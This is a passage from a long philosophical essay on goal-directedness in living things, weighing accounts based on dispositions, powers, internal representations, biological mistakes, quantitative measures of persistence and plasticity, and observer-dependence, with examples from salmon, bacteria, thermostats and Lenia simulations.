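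Appealing to ideal conditions doesn't help either, because we would have to know what the dog was trying to do before we could say whether a freezing night was ideal for it.

The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants a formula that gives the right answer in every situation, but claims about conduciveness can cover a limited range of conditions. With an intake of 2.5 litres, Ann's kidneys keep her in balance as long as she loses no more than 2.0 litres by other routes. That statement is neither endless nor trivial, and it remains true of her kidneys on a day when she loses 3 litres by those routes. Similarly, the cat's crouching would lead to a catch over a range of conditions in which a mouse comes out and nobody offers salmon. Offering the cat salmon takes it outside that range but doesn't change what would happen within it, and we never have to list everything that lies outside.

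This again raises the question of how wide the range has to be. Tugby considers one recent proposal about dispositions more promising than most. On this proposal, a thing has a disposition if it would produce the result in a suitable proportion of the cases where the trigger occurs. He also reports the worry that "suitable" makes the account trivial again. Only a tiny proportion of acorns become oaks in the conditions they actually meet, so we would have to count only the favourable conditions, and a critic can ask why only those matter. A defender can answer that a pebble wouldn't become an oak in any soil. That separates acorns from pebbles, but it doesn't tell us how wide the range has to be.

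### A power that may never show itself

Suppose the dog would leave the cave if the door opened. Tugby asks what makes this true. If it is true because the dog has the goal of leaving, then the goal explains the facts about what the dog would do, so it can't consist in those facts.

Tugby proposes to accept that answer. Many philosophers now regard dispositions as powers, which are real properties that explain what a thing would do but can't be defined in terms of what it would do. A lump of salt is soluble even if it never gets wet. On Tugby's view, goal-directedness is often a power of this kind, one that belongs to a complex system and is plastic and persistent. A heat-seeking missile has it while still in its storage bay, and a thermostat has it even if nobody ever switches it on. A missile led astray by a decoy still had the power, and its goal is whatever that power is a power to bring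 about.

This view keeps plasticity and persistence, and the goal is still an outcome rather than a thought about one, but it no longer explains directedness in other terms. Tugby draws on the philosopher Nick Kroll, for whom a power simply *is* a state directed at an end. Kroll holds that a process directed at an end would reach it if the process weren't interrupted. "Interruption" raises the same question as "obstacle", but the circularity is less of a problem for Kroll because he isn't trying to define directedness in terms that don't presuppose it.

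The philosopher David Armstrong found it puzzling that a power could be directed at something that doesn't exist. Tugby replies that dry salt is directed at dissolving as a *type* of event, rather than at a particular dissolving that never happens. He adds that such types exist even if nothing ever belongs to them, a view that goes back to Plato. The salmon example doesn't need this second claim, since plenty of salmon have reached their streams. The claim matters only for goals of a type that nothing has ever achieved.

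A more practical worry is that a hungry cat has the power to drink cream as well as to catch mice. Tugby distinguishes dormant powers from active ones, so he can say that the crouching exercises only the power to catch mice. But we can tell which power is active only by looking at what triggered the crouching and what it varies with, and that evidence rules out cream as the goal without any appeal to powers.

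The oversteering device is a worse problem. If nothing interrupts it, it swings further and further from its target, so by Kroll's principle it isn't directed at the target. Tugby allows that something inside a system can interfere with its powers, and he could treat the excessive correction as such interference. But correcting its direction is how the device would exercise a power to find the target.

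Impossible goals are also awkward for Tugby's theory. For centuries people tried to construct, with ruler and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a result about π that implies this is impossible. The people who tried had a goal, but it would be strange to say they had the power to achieve it. Tugby admits it isn't entirely clear whether his theory can accommodate such cases, though he thinks his Platonism helps with some of them.

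The theory accounts well for development. An acorn that a squirrel eats had the power to become an oak, and this doesn't require anything like a thought or a picture of an oak inside it. But the acorn's physical structure may be all there is to this power. If so, a defender of the original definition can also say that this structure, together with the laws of nature, makes it true that the acorn would have grown in good soil. Tugby accepts that lower-level properties may ground the powers of a complex system, but denies that this reduces the powers to those properties. The disagreement is then about metaphysics, and an experiment on acorns wouldn't resolve it.

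### A goal represented inside the system

Fred Adams, in 1979, and Roger Faber, in 1986, identified a system's goal by what the system internally represents. On Adams's account, as Tugby describes it, a thermostat's goal is the temperature represented by the position of its dial, even if the room never gets that warm. This view can account for failure. The oversteering device may contain a setting for its target however badly it steers, and the people who tried to square the circle knew what they were trying to do. The goal is still a state of the world, not the representation itself, but the process need not reach that state or even tend to reach it.

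Tugby objects that a thermostat has nothing resembling a mind, so it can't literally represent a temperature. We can read its dial, but we supply the meaning. Representing something that doesn't exist also seems to require intentionality, the way thoughts are about things, and intentionality may itself be teleological.

Okasha defends a more cautious version, suggesting that goal-directed processes may have in common an inner state that represents the end and is essential to explaining how the process works. This state needn't be conscious, because cognitive scientists already attribute unconscious representations to organisms and their subsystems. This partly answers Tugby's objection, which still applies to thermostats.

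It is hard to say what an inner state represents without referring to the end state. Suppose a thermostat's dial points to 20 °C, but the thermostat is miscalibrated and holds the room at 22 °C. If the dial represents 20 °C, it does so because a manufacturer printed that number there, so the goal depends on a person after all. If it represents 22 °C, it presumably does so because the thermostat keeps the room at that temperature, so the end state determines the representation rather than the reverse. Tugby reports that Ehring also accused the representation view of circularity.

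Development is even harder for the proposal to cover. Okasha says that, for a tadpole's growth to count, states of its genome would presumably have to represent the adult frog. Some philosophers have defended the idea that genes represent outcomes, but it is more controversial than the idea that brain states represent the world. The tadpoles that corrected their misshapen faces may not have needed a representation of a face. If each organ adjusts its position in response to its neighbours, as the experimenters suggested, a normal face can result even though nothing in the tadpole represents the whole face.

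### Failing by a standard

*Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) starts from failure, arguing that goal-directed activities are those that can go well or badly, correctly or mistakenly. To go well, an action has to occur when, and only when, the organism needs it, and it has to be accurate, timely and effective. This doesn't require consciousness or moral judgement. *Biological Mistakes*, by Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, contrasts organisms with atoms, which follow physical law and never make mistakes.

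Their main example is blood clotting. An injury to an artery exposes the blood to collagen, a protein. Platelets, the cell fragments that help form a clot, have a receptor for a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along the collagen, but none for injury itself. Hill and colleagues call the sequence a marker, meaning something physical that indicates a situation in which the organism may have to act. The marker usually accompanies an injury, but a fatty plaque in an artery can carry it too, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

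Such a clot is a mistake, even though the platelets have responded to the marker just as they would at a wound. This illustrates why *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* distinguishes mistakes from malfunctions. Platelets would make a different mistake if they responded to another sequence that was a poor sign of injury in the first place.

Markers also help with a natural case of the wrong-goal problem, autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own cells. Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy argued in 1984 that Nagel would have to call the destruction of those cells the goal. Hill and colleagues reply that the goal is still to destroy infectious agents, and that the immune system attacks the body's cells by mistake because it can't tell their markers from those of an infection. A defender of the end-state definition could say instead that the goal is to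 destroy whatever carries the markers. That fits the behaviour equally well, but it doesn't explain why attacking the body is a mistake.

Hunger, like thirst, fades in response to a marker of the goal, before the body has what it needs. Food takes hours to reach the tissues, but signals such as the stretching of the stomach end the meal much earlier. Since bulky food with little nourishment also stretches the stomach, an animal can stop eating without reaching the goal of nourishment.

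For some activities, success comes too late to guide the work. A bird finishes its nest before any chicks can test it, so Hill and colleagues conclude that the bird must build to an internal standard. Among zebra finches, males bring most of the material and females modify the males' work. Hill and colleagues predict that the females are correcting the nest by such a standard, but nobody has tested this.

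The evidence about birdsong is better. A young male zebra finch practises his father's song thousands of times, and certain dopamine-releasing neurons in his brain become more active the closer an attempt comes to it. Even if he never gets the song right, the activity of these neurons is physical evidence of what he was practising for.

An internal standard of this sort looks a lot like a representation of the goal, although Hill and colleagues set out to describe goal-directedness without assuming any particular mechanism. Building a nest may not require such a standard. They mention research into whether birds could build nests by simple rules, such as a fixed series of movements or responses to the part of the nest in front of them. A nest built this way could still be too shallow for the eggs, but it would then fall short of what the eggs need rather than of a standard inside the bird.

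Hill and colleagues extend the idea to development, since an animal's platelets, nerves and limbs have to be correctly assembled before it can use them. But "correctly" could mean either as in a normal animal or well enough for the animal to survive. The sea urchin larvae that Driesch grew from half an embryo had the normal form but were too small to meet the first standard, though they may have met the second.

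The choice of standard matters because Hill and colleagues assume that organisms have survival goals, such as finding food and avoiding predators, and judge actions by whether they serve those goals. This lets them explain how an action falls short of a known goal, but it doesn't help much when we are trying to find out what the goal is. Barandiaran and Rama offer a source for the standard by deriving the norms that make error possible from an organism's self-maintenance. That brings back the problem of the infected cricket, because its leap into water does nothing to maintain the cricket.

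Many failures also involve no mistake. An acorn that a squirrel eats hasn't done anything too early, too late or in the wrong place, and a salmon may navigate perfectly and still find its stream dry. Both processes responded to their circumstances as they should, but failed because those circumstances lay outside the range in which such responses lead to the goal.

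## Are goals found in organisms or read into them by observers?

Someone who says that a salmon's goal is the stream where it hatched could mean only that the fish would get there from many places and despite many mishaps. They could also mean that the salmon belongs to the same natural kind as a growing tadpole and a body keeping itself at 37 °C. A natural kind is a class, such as gold, whose members have so much in common that studying some of them tells us about the rest. Or they could mean that the goal explains why the fish is swimming. One can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others, and people who think we read goals into nature don't always make clear which they are denying.

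### Counting moves towards a goal

If the pattern is really there in the fish, we should be able to measure it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose one number for persistence and another for plasticity. On their account, something is persistent if it moves towards its goal more often than it would by chance. Let *N* be the number of moves it makes, *G* the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* the probability that a random move would do so. Persistence is then

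*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

Something that moves at random scores about 0, and something that never makes a wrong move scores 1. On an open line *R* is 0.5, because half of all random moves go the right way. *R* is higher at the rim of a dish, where a bacterium tends to move towards food in the middle because it can't go any further out, so the formula gives it less credit for doing so.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of something's path to the goal against its starting distance from the goal, fit a straight line and divide 1 by the slope. If it always heads straight for the goal, its path is as long as its starting distance, so the slope and the plasticity are both 1. If every extra centimetre of starting distance adds two centimetres to the path, the plasticity is 0.5. Earlier philosophers had asked only whether a system can reach its goal from various starting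 points. But on an open line or surface, even something that moves at random will eventually reach any given place, so reaching the goal is little evidence of goal-directedness.

They tried both measures on recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. They noted each bacterium's position every half second. In one typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.3 per cent) went up the gradient, which gives a persistence of about 0.045. The bias is very small, but about 600 more moves than half went up the gradient, which is far more than chance is likely to produce.

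In the second experiment, a person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger between the points of a grid. Over 40 searches, the searcher began to feel warmth at an average of about 4 grid units (10 cm) from the source. When the finger was between 3 and 4 units away, 85 of 120 moves (0.71) brought it closer. The probability of a random move doing so was about 0.44, so the persistence was (0.71 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or about 0.48.

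| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in the channel | About 0.04 in most of it | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the finishing line |
| Person searching for heat | 0.39 to 0.48 within 4 units, 0.09 to 0.26 from 4 to 12 units | 0.18 |

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria had less persistence and more plasticity. The searcher's results support the conclusion about degrees, because persistence was clearly higher where the finger could feel the heat.

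The evidence for independence is weaker. Lee and McShea warn against comparing a bacterium with a person when the experiments were so different, and some of the differences affected the scores. The finger could move only along grid lines, but they measured its starting distance in a straight line. If the source was 3 units across and 4 units up, it was 5 units away but took at least 7 steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher would have scored well below 1.

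The bacteria, on the other hand, probably scored too high. Only those that reached the finishing line during the recording were counted, and slow bacteria that started far away were the least likely to reach it. Leaving out the longest paths from the most distant starting points makes the slope shallower and the plasticity higher. Lee and McShea mention the missing bacteria but see no reason to expect a bias.

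### Full marks for a marble

A marble in a bowl of thick oil creeps straight to the bottom. Every move brings it closer and its path is as long as its starting distance, so its persistence and plasticity are both 1, higher than those of the bacteria and the person. McShea's field theory counts a marble as goal-directed only to a low degree, so the degree he has in mind must depend on more than these two measures.

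This doesn't refute the measures, because Lee and McShea set no minimum score and say that the measures can't show whether a system has a goal. The measures are for comparing systems that we already regard as goal-directed, or one system in different conditions. For example, we could use them to find out whether people are less persistent when tired.

Researchers also have to specify the goal before they can start counting. To measure the plasticity of the bacteria, Lee and McShea drew an imaginary finishing line across the channel at an arbitrary place. When they moved the line further up the gradient, the plasticity fell from 0.71 to 0.50. Nothing about the line would have made a bacterium stop there, so it was not an end state. These numbers measure how directly the bacteria travelled up the gradient, but not whether they would have stayed at the top. To measure maintenance as well, an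 experimenter would have to push a system out of the state it had reached and record how often and how quickly it returned.

The choice of goal also affects what counts as interference. If a bacterium seeks both light and food, an observer measuring its search for one has to correct for the effect of the other. But choosing which goal to test doesn't determine the result. If Lee and McShea had guessed that the bacteria were heading for the weak end of the gradient, they would have got a negative score over most of the channel.

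Counting moves in this way penalises detours. A dog that runs round a fence to reach its dinner moves away from the dinner at first, and each such step lowers its persistence unless *R* allows for the fence. Watson (2023) treats such behaviour as central in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*. He quantifies how well a system resolves conflicts between its parts, and resolving them requires the system to forgo a short-term gain for a better result later. A marble scores badly on this measure because it rolls into the first dent and stays there. But temperature regulation might also score badly, because it mostly just reduces the present error. A measure that ranks the marble as low as we want may therefore rank some standard examples of goal-directedness much lower than we expected.

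### The shape of a basin

Heylighen excludes the marble by requiring goal-directed systems to be far from equilibrium. Cool and colleagues object that this also excludes the travelling patterns in their Lenia simulation, which recover their shapes after many disturbances but have no variable that represents energy. They suggest that the geometry of attractors and basins might be enough for a general measure of goal-directedness that places marbles, Lenia patterns and animals on one scale. The measure might take account of how a pattern can change while remaining the same pattern, and of what happens near the edge of its basin. They leave open whether this would work.

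Their own results suggest why it would be difficult. Which of two patterns copes better can depend on what we do to them. When they blocked a small patch of one pattern, which they call K6s, it never died, though at some points the patch turned it into something else. Another pattern, the Orbium, died if the patch was in the middle of its front edge. But when the patterns travelled through layouts with larger blocked regions, the Orbium survived longest on average, partly because disturbances near its vulnerable front make it turn, so it often avoids the worst of them.

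In the Game of Life, a simpler simulation whose cells are either on or off, an earlier researcher classified all 2^24 (almost 17 million) disturbances to the surroundings of a small travelling pattern. Lenia's cells take a continuous range of values, so there are infinitely many possible disturbances and we can't test them all. Cool and colleagues therefore map only the part of a basin that one type of disturbance reaches.

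The size of a basin of attraction alone wouldn't be a good measure of goal-directedness. A marble in a washing-up bowl has a larger basin than a marble in a teacup, but it isn't more goal-directed. When a Lenia pattern dies, it leaves a blank grid that stays blank, so the blank grid is an attractor too. Anyone who measures goal-directedness by geometry would have to explain why the pattern's shape is its goal and the blank grid isn't.

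Observers also had to decide when a pattern had recovered. Cool and colleagues compared patterns by listing the values of their active cells in order of size, regardless of where the cells were, so a scrambled pattern with the same values would count as unchanged. They chose this method because it ignores position and direction and reliably separates healthy patterns from dead or transformed ones. A different method might classify some recoveries differently, but the most fragile of the four patterns would not recover as often as the Orbium under any method.

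### One kind or many?

Okasha doubts that the processes philosophers call goal-directed form a natural kind. One of his reasons is that biologists rarely use the term outside neuroscience and psychology, whereas they talk about functions all the time. He admits that this isn't decisive, since people can attribute goals without using the word. Biologists also have words for parts of the idea, such as "homeostasis", or "robustness" for reaching the same result from different starting points. But they use several words and seem content without a general one, which gives Okasha some support.

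Okasha's second, more serious reason is that the processes we call goal-directed may be only superficially alike. A tadpole turns into a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its stream, but according to Okasha, understanding how one of these happens doesn't help us understand how the others do.

An engineer who has never studied physiology could predict some of the ways a body's regulation can fail, because different regulated systems can fail in the same way. A simple temperature regulator and an engine with a governor both settle away from their set points under a steady load, and for the same reason. Overcorrection likewise has the same effect on a steering device as on the hand of a patient with a damaged cerebellum.

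However, these lessons apply to systems with negative feedback, which are not the same class as goal-directed processes. The marble in thick oil obeys the same equation as the simple temperature regulator, while a snake's strike is not corrected once it begins. If there is a natural kind here, it may be feedback control rather than goal-directedness, in which case Okasha's doubt would remain.

But a class can be real without being a natural kind. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, and botulinum toxin stops nerves from signalling to muscles. We learn very little about one by studying how the other works, yet both are poisonous, and would be even if nobody had ever noticed. Whether something is poisonous also depends on the dose and the animal, since an amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can kill a dog. If "goal-directed" is like "poisonous", it classifies processes by what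 they tend to bring about, not by how they do it. Defining a goal as a stable end state requires only this, so the definition can be correct even if tadpoles and salmon have no mechanism in common.

Okasha thinks that because we call deliberate human action goal-directed, we must be grouping goal-directed behaviours together for some other reason. People often drop a goal after one failure or take up another, so their behaviour can lack persistence, yet everyone counts it as goal-directed. He infers that we do so because the person has a goal in mind. On the end-state definition, a person who drops a goal easily was only weakly directed at it, and one who never formed any tendency to achieve it wasn't directed at it at all. The second conclusion is awkward if the person sincerely meant to write a novel but never began. The definition covers much human action, but it doesn't capture everything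 we mean by having a goal in mind.

### Purpose where there is none

Okasha's remaining reason is psychological. Many experiments suggest that people see intentions and purposes where none exist, and he thinks this tendency may affect scientists and philosophers too. Perhaps a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and the production of immune cells have nothing in common except that they strike us as the work of something with a goal in mind.

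*Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, a 2013 study by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen and two colleagues, asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge whether explanations were true or false. Some explanations gave a purpose to something that has none, such as the claim that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. Some scientists had about three seconds for each judgement, while others could take as long as they liked. The hurried scientists accepted more false purposes, though they still did well on the control items. Students and other members of the public accepted more false purposes than the scientists did, and they also accepted more when hurried.

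Scholars in the humanities did about as well as the physical scientists. A long education therefore seems to weaken the tendency but not remove it, and specialising in science seems to make no further difference. Although Nagel and Mayr had decades rather than three seconds to think about salmon, a tendency this persistent could still have influenced which examples seemed obvious to them.

However, the definition can correct such mistakes. Trees don't produce more oxygen when the animals around them are short of breath, so their oxygen production is not directed towards animal breathing as an end state.

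There is also evidence that our impressions of purpose respond to something real. In 2009 the psychologists Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl showed people several discs moving around a screen and asked whether one was chasing another. People were good at detecting a chase when the pursuer headed almost directly for its target, and got worse the further it could stray from that direction. They correctly noticed that one disc kept adjusting its course towards another, though anyone who took the discs to have minds was mistaken.

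The hunting of *Portia* spiders, which Okasha discusses, illustrates the same distinction. A *Portia* spider often has to take a detour on which it loses sight of its prey, and it appears to study the ground and plan a route first. Experiments indicate that it instead chooses its direction from moment to moment, without planning, by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, so anyone who credited it with a plan was projecting. But the spider still reaches its prey by different routes from different places, so the finding is no reason to deny that catching the prey is its goal in the sense of a stable end state.

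### Where the system ends

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) uses physics to make a different argument for the importance of observers. It starts from the fact that a goal-directed system reaches the same final state from many initial ones, so we can't work out from the final state where the system started. But the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, so information about the past can't vanish and must have gone outside the system.

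Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules through from right to left but not from left to right, until all of them are on the left. Suppose there are only three molecules. Each could have started on either side, so there were eight possible arrangements at the start, and there is only one at the end. The entropy of the gas, roughly the number of arrangements it might be in, has fallen. If we look at the gas alone, it seems to have the goal of gathering in the left chamber.

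The demon had to observe the molecules to do this, and its memory now holds a record of what it saw. If we count the demon as part of the system, there were eight possibilities at the start and there are still eight at the end, one for each record, so the system hasn't converged on a single state. Samengo concludes that whether a system has a goal depends on where the observer draws its boundary. In her view, a plant seems to aim at growth only because we count what grows every spring as the plant and leave out the dirt that falls from it every autumn.

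Samengo is right that the boundary matters, but this doesn't make goals a product of observation. We can choose whether to measure a train's speed relative to the track or to another train, but once we choose, the speed is a matter of fact. Likewise, once we choose to describe the gas without the demon, it is a fact that the gas ends up on the left from any starting arrangement. Under the definition, a state is already a goal only in relation to some process. Her argument adds the requirement that we specify what the process includes.

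Samengo also claims that a goal can be ascribed to any system whose entropy falls. This criterion is far too broad. The entropy of a hot piece of iron falls as it cools to room temperature and its heat passes into the air, yet this was one of Mayr's examples of a process without a goal. She would answer that in practice observers don't ascribe purposes to every such system. They do so only when the source of the order isn't obvious or would be too much trouble to describe, because ascribing a purpose then helps them predict what will happen. We can't follow every nerve cell in a dog's brain, so we say that the dog wants to bury its bone.

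That may well explain why people talk about goals, but if it defined what goals are, a dog would gradually lose its goals as we learned more about its brain. The dog buries its bone wherever it finds soft ground, regardless of how much we know about what goes on inside it. Nagel's reliance on the *known* laws of nature has the same drawback.

### Is death a goal?

In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne criticise the recent enthusiasm for treating organisms as agents. Some of their arguments apply directly to the definition of a goal as a stable end state. They point out that animals and plants tend towards death from many starting conditions and despite many disturbances. Living things also tend to stay close to the ground because of gravity. If plasticity and persistence are enough for a goal, death and closeness to the ground seem to be goals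 of nearly everything alive.

Death is a good example because it is about as stable as an end state can be. But a process is conducive to an end state, in Sommerhoff's sense, only if its responses match the circumstances and mismatched responses would fail. Ann's kidneys would not keep her in balance if they produced little urine on a mild day and a lot on a hot one. Death requires no such matching, since an animal will die eventually even if it drinks when it needs water, and sooner if it doesn't. Being close to the ground doesn't require it either, since most organisms will be there whatever they do.

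DiFrisco and Gawne discuss male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials that mate so frantically in the breeding season that their bodies break down and they die soon afterwards. When researchers kept males away from females, the males lived longer. If death were their goal, we would expect the isolated males to have died at the usual time by some other means.

This answer doesn't solve the equilibrium problem, because the pull on a marble in a bowl varies with the marble's position in a way that brings it back to the bottom. The answer does exclude end states that come about regardless of what the system does.

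*Biological agency* also takes up Okasha's complaint that behaviour doesn't settle which goal a system has. If a stem cell turns into a muscle cell, was that its goal? If it dies instead, was its goal to die? DiFrisco and Gawne say that a goal explains nothing unless we can detect it by something other than the outcome. In psychology, people can tell us their goals, but in other fields they doubt that we can detect goals independently without referring to natural selection.

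They would be right if the actual outcome were our only evidence, but we can also disturb a system to find out what it would do in other circumstances, as in the test for the controlled variable. A biologist could change the signals that reach the stem cell and see whether it becomes a muscle cell anyway. If it becomes whatever the signals specify, being a muscle cell was not its goal, though a steady supply of muscle cells may be a goal of the tissue that sends the signals. Such experiments won't always give a clear answer.

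### What a goal adds to an explanation

DiFrisco and Gawne mainly argue against the idea that goals explain things that mechanisms and natural selection can't. They argue that saying a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing gives us nothing to test by experiment and doesn't let us predict when healing will go wrong. Biologists explain healing by tracing the signals through which clotting, inflammation and the growth of new cells regulate one another, and they use natural selection to explain why organisms have these feedback mechanisms. On this view, goal-directedness in most organisms is just adaptation, and the only other kind is found in a few animals with complex nervous systems, which also represent goals to themselves.

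Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, complains that this critique's target is too broad. He agrees that claiming neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency would be bold and would require very good evidence.

Before the critique appeared, two sympathetic philosophers, Nahas and Sachs, pointed out in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* that some theories use goals to explain what organisms do, as Walsh's does, while others try to explain how there can be goals in the first place. This distinction helps show which theories the critique targets. Theories of self-maintenance, such as Mossio and Bich's, are of the second kind, so their defenders could agree with DiFrisco and Gawne that goal-directedness is something to be explained. Nahas and Sachs also separate the question of whether biologists need goals in their theories from the question of whether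 goals help philosophers understand how minds fit into nature. If the idea of agency has produced no successful research in biology, that is a reason to doubt that biologists need it, but not necessarily a reason to doubt that it helps philosophers.

Identifying goals with adaptation has its own problems. Some insects lay their eggs on glass panes and car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that this behaviour is directed at anything only because selection once favoured laying eggs on water. This explains well how the insects came to behave as they do, but to predict which surfaces they will choose next, we have to find out what they are now disposed to seek. The Lenia patterns are a harder case for equating goals with adaptation, because they regain their shapes without having any ancestors that natural selection could have favoured.

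The claim that goals can't be tested by experiment is also doubtful. When aspirin lowers a feverish patient's set point, DiFrisco and Gawne could correctly say that it does so by acting on a mechanism. But someone who knows nothing about the pathways involved can still predict from the fall in the set point that the patient will start to sweat and perhaps ask for a cold drink. This illustrates Bourrat and Barron's claim that explanations by goals can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. They add that such explanations risk leaving things out. In this case, the fall in the set point doesn't explain how aspirin caused it or why aspirin sometimes fails to.

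Fulda holds that an acceptable theory of agency must show both where agency belongs among the causes of things and that explanations can't do without it. The definition of a goal as a stable end state doesn't have to meet the second requirement. Even if a complete account of salmon's nerves, muscles and evolutionary history made all talk of goals unnecessary, salmon would still reach their streams by varied routes.

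The definition still needs end states to explain something. We called the stream the salmon's goal, and not just the place where it ends up, because we have to mention the stream to explain why the fish's different movements suit its different circumstances. If end states explained nothing, the definition would still describe a real pattern, but we would have no good reason to call those end states "goals".

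The critics' own explanations suggest that end states do explain something. To say that feedback keeps a patient's temperature steady, we have to say which value the feedback restores, and the definition calls that value a goal. DiFrisco dislikes the psychological vocabulary. He thinks that talk of agency throughout biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to all living things (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The definition doesn't attribute self-awareness to anything, but Kelemen's findings about hurried scientists give us reason to expect that some readers will still take the word "goal" to imply a mind.
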